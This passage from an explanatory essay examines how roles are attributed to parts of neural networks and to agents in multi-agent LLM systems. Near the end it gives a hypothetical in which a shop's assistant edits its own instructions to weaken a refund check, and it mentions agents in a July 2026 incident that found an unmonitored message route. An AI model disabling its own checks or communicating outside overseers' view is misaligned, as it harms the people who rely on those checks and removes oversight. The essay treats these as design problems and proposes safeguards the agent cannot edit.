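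In the simplest experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Many of the transistors made no difference when disabled, and about as many others stopped all three games from starting. A smaller number were each essential to just one game. By the logic of many studies of brain damage, these would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

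Engineers know that the chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its transistors form simple circuits that any program can use to add, store or move numbers. A transistor may be essential for only one of three games because only that game uses a particular operation, but a fourth game might need it too. For the same reason, labelling an expert "legal" after testing it on nine subjects could be misleading.

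Other methods also produced results that looked credible but had little value. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the most recent point on the screen, which looked like a nerve cell's tuning to a stimulus. But the functions of these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. Jonas and Kording concluded that such analyses can find real structure in data without showing how a system processes information, and that collecting more data wouldn't solve this.

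#### Do better experiments solve the problem?

Kästner and Crook answered such doubts by saying that AI researchers have complete access to their networks, and so can do far better experiments than neuroscientists. They are right, but Jonas and Kording had nearly the same access to their simulated chip. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, and they still reached misleading conclusions about what the transistors did. Access therefore isn't enough if researchers only test what breaks when a part is missing.

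A more convincing reply is that researchers can run better tests. Replacing an activation with one from a chosen input tests a claim about what a part carries, and can show that the claim is wrong in ways that simply removing the part can't. Researchers can also train the same model twice with one difference, as Qiu and colleagues did with load balancing, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

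Such experiments have refuted many labels and confirmed far fewer. Jonas and Kording suggested using systems like their chip to check methods of analysis before trusting them on a brain. Researchers could check automatic labels the same way, by building or training a network whose parts have known functions, hiding those functions from the explainer, and counting how many it recovers.

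## What happens when roles form during operation or are chosen by automated search?

Whole agents are easier to observe than attention heads or experts because they exchange messages that anyone can read. But like heads and experts, they can have roles that no person chose, either because agents that start alike divide the work as they interact or because a program designs the system.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

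*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a guessing game to test whether similar agents come to take on different roles. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. To reach a target such as 203, some agents have to guess higher than others, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten.

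Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the game's instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

To look for roles, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 200, a guess of 26 gives a deviation *y* of 6. For each group, Riedl compared two statistical models:

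*y* = β₀ + *u*(round) + ε

*y* = β₀ + *u*(round) + *u*(agent) + ε

The term *u*(round) represents shifts that affect the whole group, *u*(agent) is each agent's own tendency to guess high or low, and ε is the remaining variation. If the second model fits significantly better, the agents differ consistently. A third model also let each agent's tendency change at its own rate.

Agents differed significantly even in many of the plain groups, but this is weak evidence of roles. Riedl counted a group if either of two comparisons reached the 5 per cent significance level, which can happen by chance in up to 10 per cent of groups. Each agent also saw its own earlier guesses, so one unusually high guess could affect the next few. Riedl attributes the differences in plain groups to random variation and temporary drift.

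Agents with personas differed more, and those with the extra instruction differed most. Further tests with shuffled guesses and with time trends removed indicated that different learning speeds couldn't explain all of these differences. The differences lasted within a game, but each group played only one, so it's unclear whether an agent would take the same role in another game.

Agents have different roles only if their differences contribute to the whole, so Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. After correction for chance, the guesses had predictive value only in the groups told to think about others, not in the plain or persona groups. That instruction gave guessing higher or lower as an example of a role, so these groups didn't invent their division of labour unprompted. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three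 conditions.

### Copies and mixed groups

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put agents in a group chat to plan a project such as a food delivery app. The usual prompt gave each agent a neutral nickname and a list of the other agents, but no role. Two language models labelled every message for five kinds of behaviour, including leading, agreeing and small talk. The similarity score below is 1 if two agents showed these behaviours in the same proportions.

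| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Seven different models | 0.56 |
| Different models, no list of the other agents | 0.56 |
| Different models, no nickname | 0.68 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

The copies serve as a useful control: they scored 0.85 instead of 1, which shows roughly how different agents can look because of chance and their place in the conversation alone. Agents in the mixed groups clearly differed more than that, but this could just be because each model has its own style.

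El Kandoussi argues that the differences arise from interaction, because only 4 per cent of messages showed any of the five behaviours when agents worked alone, compared with 64 per cent in groups. But an agent working alone has no other agents to lead or agree with. A better test would put the same model into different groups and check whether its behaviour changed with the other agents in the group.

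The paper also recommends telling agents who they are and who else is present. But removing the list of other agents changed nothing, and removing the nickname had no statistically significant effect. Only the empty prompt clearly made the agents more alike, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the prompt mattered.

### A new role for every task

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared groups of agents that chose their own roles with groups whose roles were assigned by a coordinator. In the sequential arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. In the coordinated arrangement, one agent assigned all the roles and the others worked in parallel. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language-model judge gave the sequential groups an average score of 0.875 out of 1 and the coordinated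 groups 0.767.

Dochkina concludes that assigning fixed roles in advance is an "anti-pattern". The comparison doesn't establish that, because the sequential agents both chose their roles and could read one another's work. A separate experiment with eight agents compared free and fixed roles more directly. Free roles raised Claude's score slightly, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered the score of another model, GLM-5, from 0.574 to 0.519. Yet GLM-5 had done better in the sequential arrangement than in the coordinated one, which suggests that seeing finished work helped more than choosing a role.

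The chosen roles didn't last. Eight agents produced 5,006 different role names over the experiments, and with 64 agents, more than half of the names appeared only once. These figures count names rather than jobs, and a "risk analyst" and a "risk assessor" may do identical work. Roles were much more stable in experiments where agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks to match, because a role can persist only if something carries over from one task to the next.

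### Roles that only the observer sees

Before calling a difference between copies of a model a role, researchers need to know how much the model's replies to the same prompt vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found that, at a common randomness setting, every reply was different in some cases. With enough replies to choose from, an observer could easily pick out a "leader" and a "sceptic" among ten copies even if they differed only by chance.

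Statistical methods can also produce roles whenever researchers look for them. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) analysed 90,704 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It sorted them into six "structural roles" by features such as how many others they interacted with. The groups scored 0.914 on a measure of separation whose maximum is 1, but 93.5 per cent of the agents fell into one uniform group, which raised the score, according to the paper. The other groups describe positions in the network, which don't show what the agents contribute. Another analysis of the site, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), found that others soon replaced influential agents and no stable leadership formed.

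Using models to label agents' messages adds errors. El Kandoussi included a discontinued model that returned only error messages, to see whether other agents would take over its work. The labelling models at first counted messages addressed to everyone as attempts to compensate, until a human check caught the mistake. After correction, the main condition had 13 real cases across 21 runs. In eight of them an agent only noted the absence, and in five an agent took over or redistributed tasks.

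### Drifting out of an assigned role

Assigned roles can also change in use. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, studied teams of ten to twelve agents with titles such as "retriever" and "verifier". On a benchmark of office workflows, a judge found that 67 to 73 per cent of messages fitted the sender's role when only a prompt defined that role. The three-agent mathematics teams described earlier kept to their roles much better, perhaps because their conversations were shorter and involved fewer roles.

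Maliha and colleagues found that leaving one's own role correlated strongly (0.76) with entering another's, and they conclude that agents drift towards one another's roles. Their definitions partly guarantee this correlation. They represent each message as a point in a space of behaviours and measure overlap with all the other roles combined. If those roles cover most of the space, almost any point outside an agent's own role lies inside another agent's.

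*Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42 per cent fall in task success from drift, but the figure comes from a simulation, which is weaker evidence than data from deployed systems.

### Programs that design agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced a search in which one language model, the "meta agent", writes the code for others:

1. The search starts with an archive of known designs, such as one in which a model criticises and revises its own answer.
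2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes it as a program, and revises it twice to make sure it is new.
3. The system runs the program on validation questions and calculates a score. If there are errors, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to fix them.
4. The design enters the archive with its score, and the search returns to step 2.

In one experiment, 25 rounds of automated search produced a design for solving visual puzzles that combined several attempts at an answer with feedback from "experts" on traits such as efficiency and simplicity. It beat the hand-made designs on separate test questions. The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date, but later systems extend the same search process.

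In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, following instructions from a fixed component that people wrote. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that component editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both agents. The underlying model and the evaluation stay fixed. In the main experiments, so does the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Some versions added a persistent memory and a record of their own performance.

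### Are the module names evidence?

The meta agent in Hu and colleagues' search named all the example designs in the paper and described each idea before the system had tested it. Such a name is evidence of what the module was prompted to do, much like a name a programmer chooses to describe what they hope their code will do. The search then scores only the whole design, so a module called "efficiency expert" may survive because it gives the model another attempt at the problem.

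Hu and colleagues argue that designs written as code are easier to interpret because people can read them. This is true of a system's parts and how they connect. An engineer can see from the code that the expert's comments go to a revising step, but not whether those comments are about efficiency or whether they change the answer.

Removing modules gives better evidence. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SHarP* with four harnesses, meaning the tools, instructions and control code around a model. One harness, OpenHands, solved 29 per cent of a set of general questions with all 27 of its removable modules, 35 per cent with 24 removed, and 14 per cent with all of them removed. The 35 per cent was the best result from about ten versions, so luck may explain some of the gain. But most of the modules clearly weren't needed for these questions, whatever their names suggested.

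In a shopping task, an agent had a module called "shopping cost strategy", which contained an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives. The agent had already assembled the correct basket, but it made 26 more searches and looked up 26 more products without changing the basket. Without the module, it chose the same five products at the same price and used 74 per cent fewer tokens. The module's name accurately described its instruction but was a poor description of what it contributed to this run.

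People designed most of the modules in these harnesses, so the results don't show that machine-made names are worse. It can also be hard to work out what the parts of an automatically generated system do by removing them. In *OOPMAS* (2026), which generates teams of agents, removing any one of the named optimisation components changed accuracy by no more than about 3.5 points. In *A²Flow* (2025), where a model extracts its own building blocks from examples, removing the first extraction step lowered a mathematics score from 58.5 to 49.6 per cent. A baseline without any of the new modules scored 56.2, so the remaining modules lowered the score when used without that step.

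*FlowSteer* (2026) claims that its trained designer chooses building blocks "by function rather than by memorized names". Its evidence is that performance fell when verification blocks were missing and held up when other blocks were added or substituted. This shows that the available blocks matter. Researchers could test whether names guide the choice by swapping the names of two blocks and seeing which one the designer picks.

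*Hyperagents* includes a more convincing test of whether a part's label describes what it does. Zhang and colleagues took programs that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used them to create agents for grading mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. The part called a meta agent therefore helped make better agents, even in a new field.

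### When the description expires

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that changes its own tools while working on a task. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites findings that the behaviour of Moltbook agents depends mostly on a set-up file, which some of the agents can edit. A description of an agent that can change its own tools or set-up file can become false during a run.

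Suppose the online shop lets its support assistant edit its own instructions. In the morning, the checker compares every refund with the calculator's figure. At noon, after complaints about slow replies, the assistant limits the check to refunds above €100. The shop's description is now wrong about the €68 headphones, whose refund is no longer checked, even though every box and arrow in the diagram is the same.

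A different problem arises if the shop replaces the drafter and checker with three copies of a model that share each case and have no assigned jobs. For a week, copy B always compares the amounts. Then one day it doesn't, and a wrong refund goes out. On Cummins's account, functions don't depend on anyone's intentions, so comparing amounts was B's function that week. But B had no specification, so there is no standard for calling its omission an error. The rule of blaming the component that had the duty to catch a mistake can't be applied, because no copy had that duty. Looking for the earliest correction that would have made the run succeed still identifies the copy that wrote the wrong amount, but not which copy should have checked it.

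### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to date the description and tie it to one version of the code, prompts, set-up files and model. A statement such as "In version 14, from 1 to 7 March, copy B compared the amounts in 96 of 100 sampled cases" remains true after the system changes. The shop has to save all of these components at each change, and tests of version 14 are only weak evidence about version 15. If the assistant rewrites itself for every customer, the shop can document past cases but will have little basis for predicting the next one.

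Inferring roles from repeated behaviour requires many runs under stable conditions. The shop could have someone label messages without seeing who sent them, compare the pattern with shuffled data, and check that it predicts new cases. It should then remove or swap copies to find out whether the behaviour contributes anything. A fast-changing system may have changed by the time this is finished. For Dochkina's agents, which took new roles for each task, this method would probably describe the arrangement rather than any one agent.

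Once the shop knows that a role is useful, it could write the role down and enforce it. Maliha and colleagues check each message against a written contract and have the model rewrite messages that break it. With ten copies of one model, this raised success on the office workflows from 61 to 75 per cent, compared with 68 for the best alternative. None of the alternatives gave agents a second attempt at a message, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself. Enforcement also takes extra model calls and could stop an agent from stepping in when another fails.

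Fixed interfaces let the agents divide the work as they choose but restrict what they can pass on. The shop could require every reply to state the refund in a separate field, and have an ordinary program compare that field with the calculator's figure. This check works whichever copy wrote the reply, as long as the assistant can't edit the check. Dochkina's most successful arrangement fixed the order of work and left the roles open, so some fixed structure needn't lower quality.

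The comparison covers only the refund, however, so a wrong deadline in the text would still get through. It also rules out any design that needs a different format. And the shop has to check that the copies have no other route for messages, since the agents in the July 2026 incident found one.
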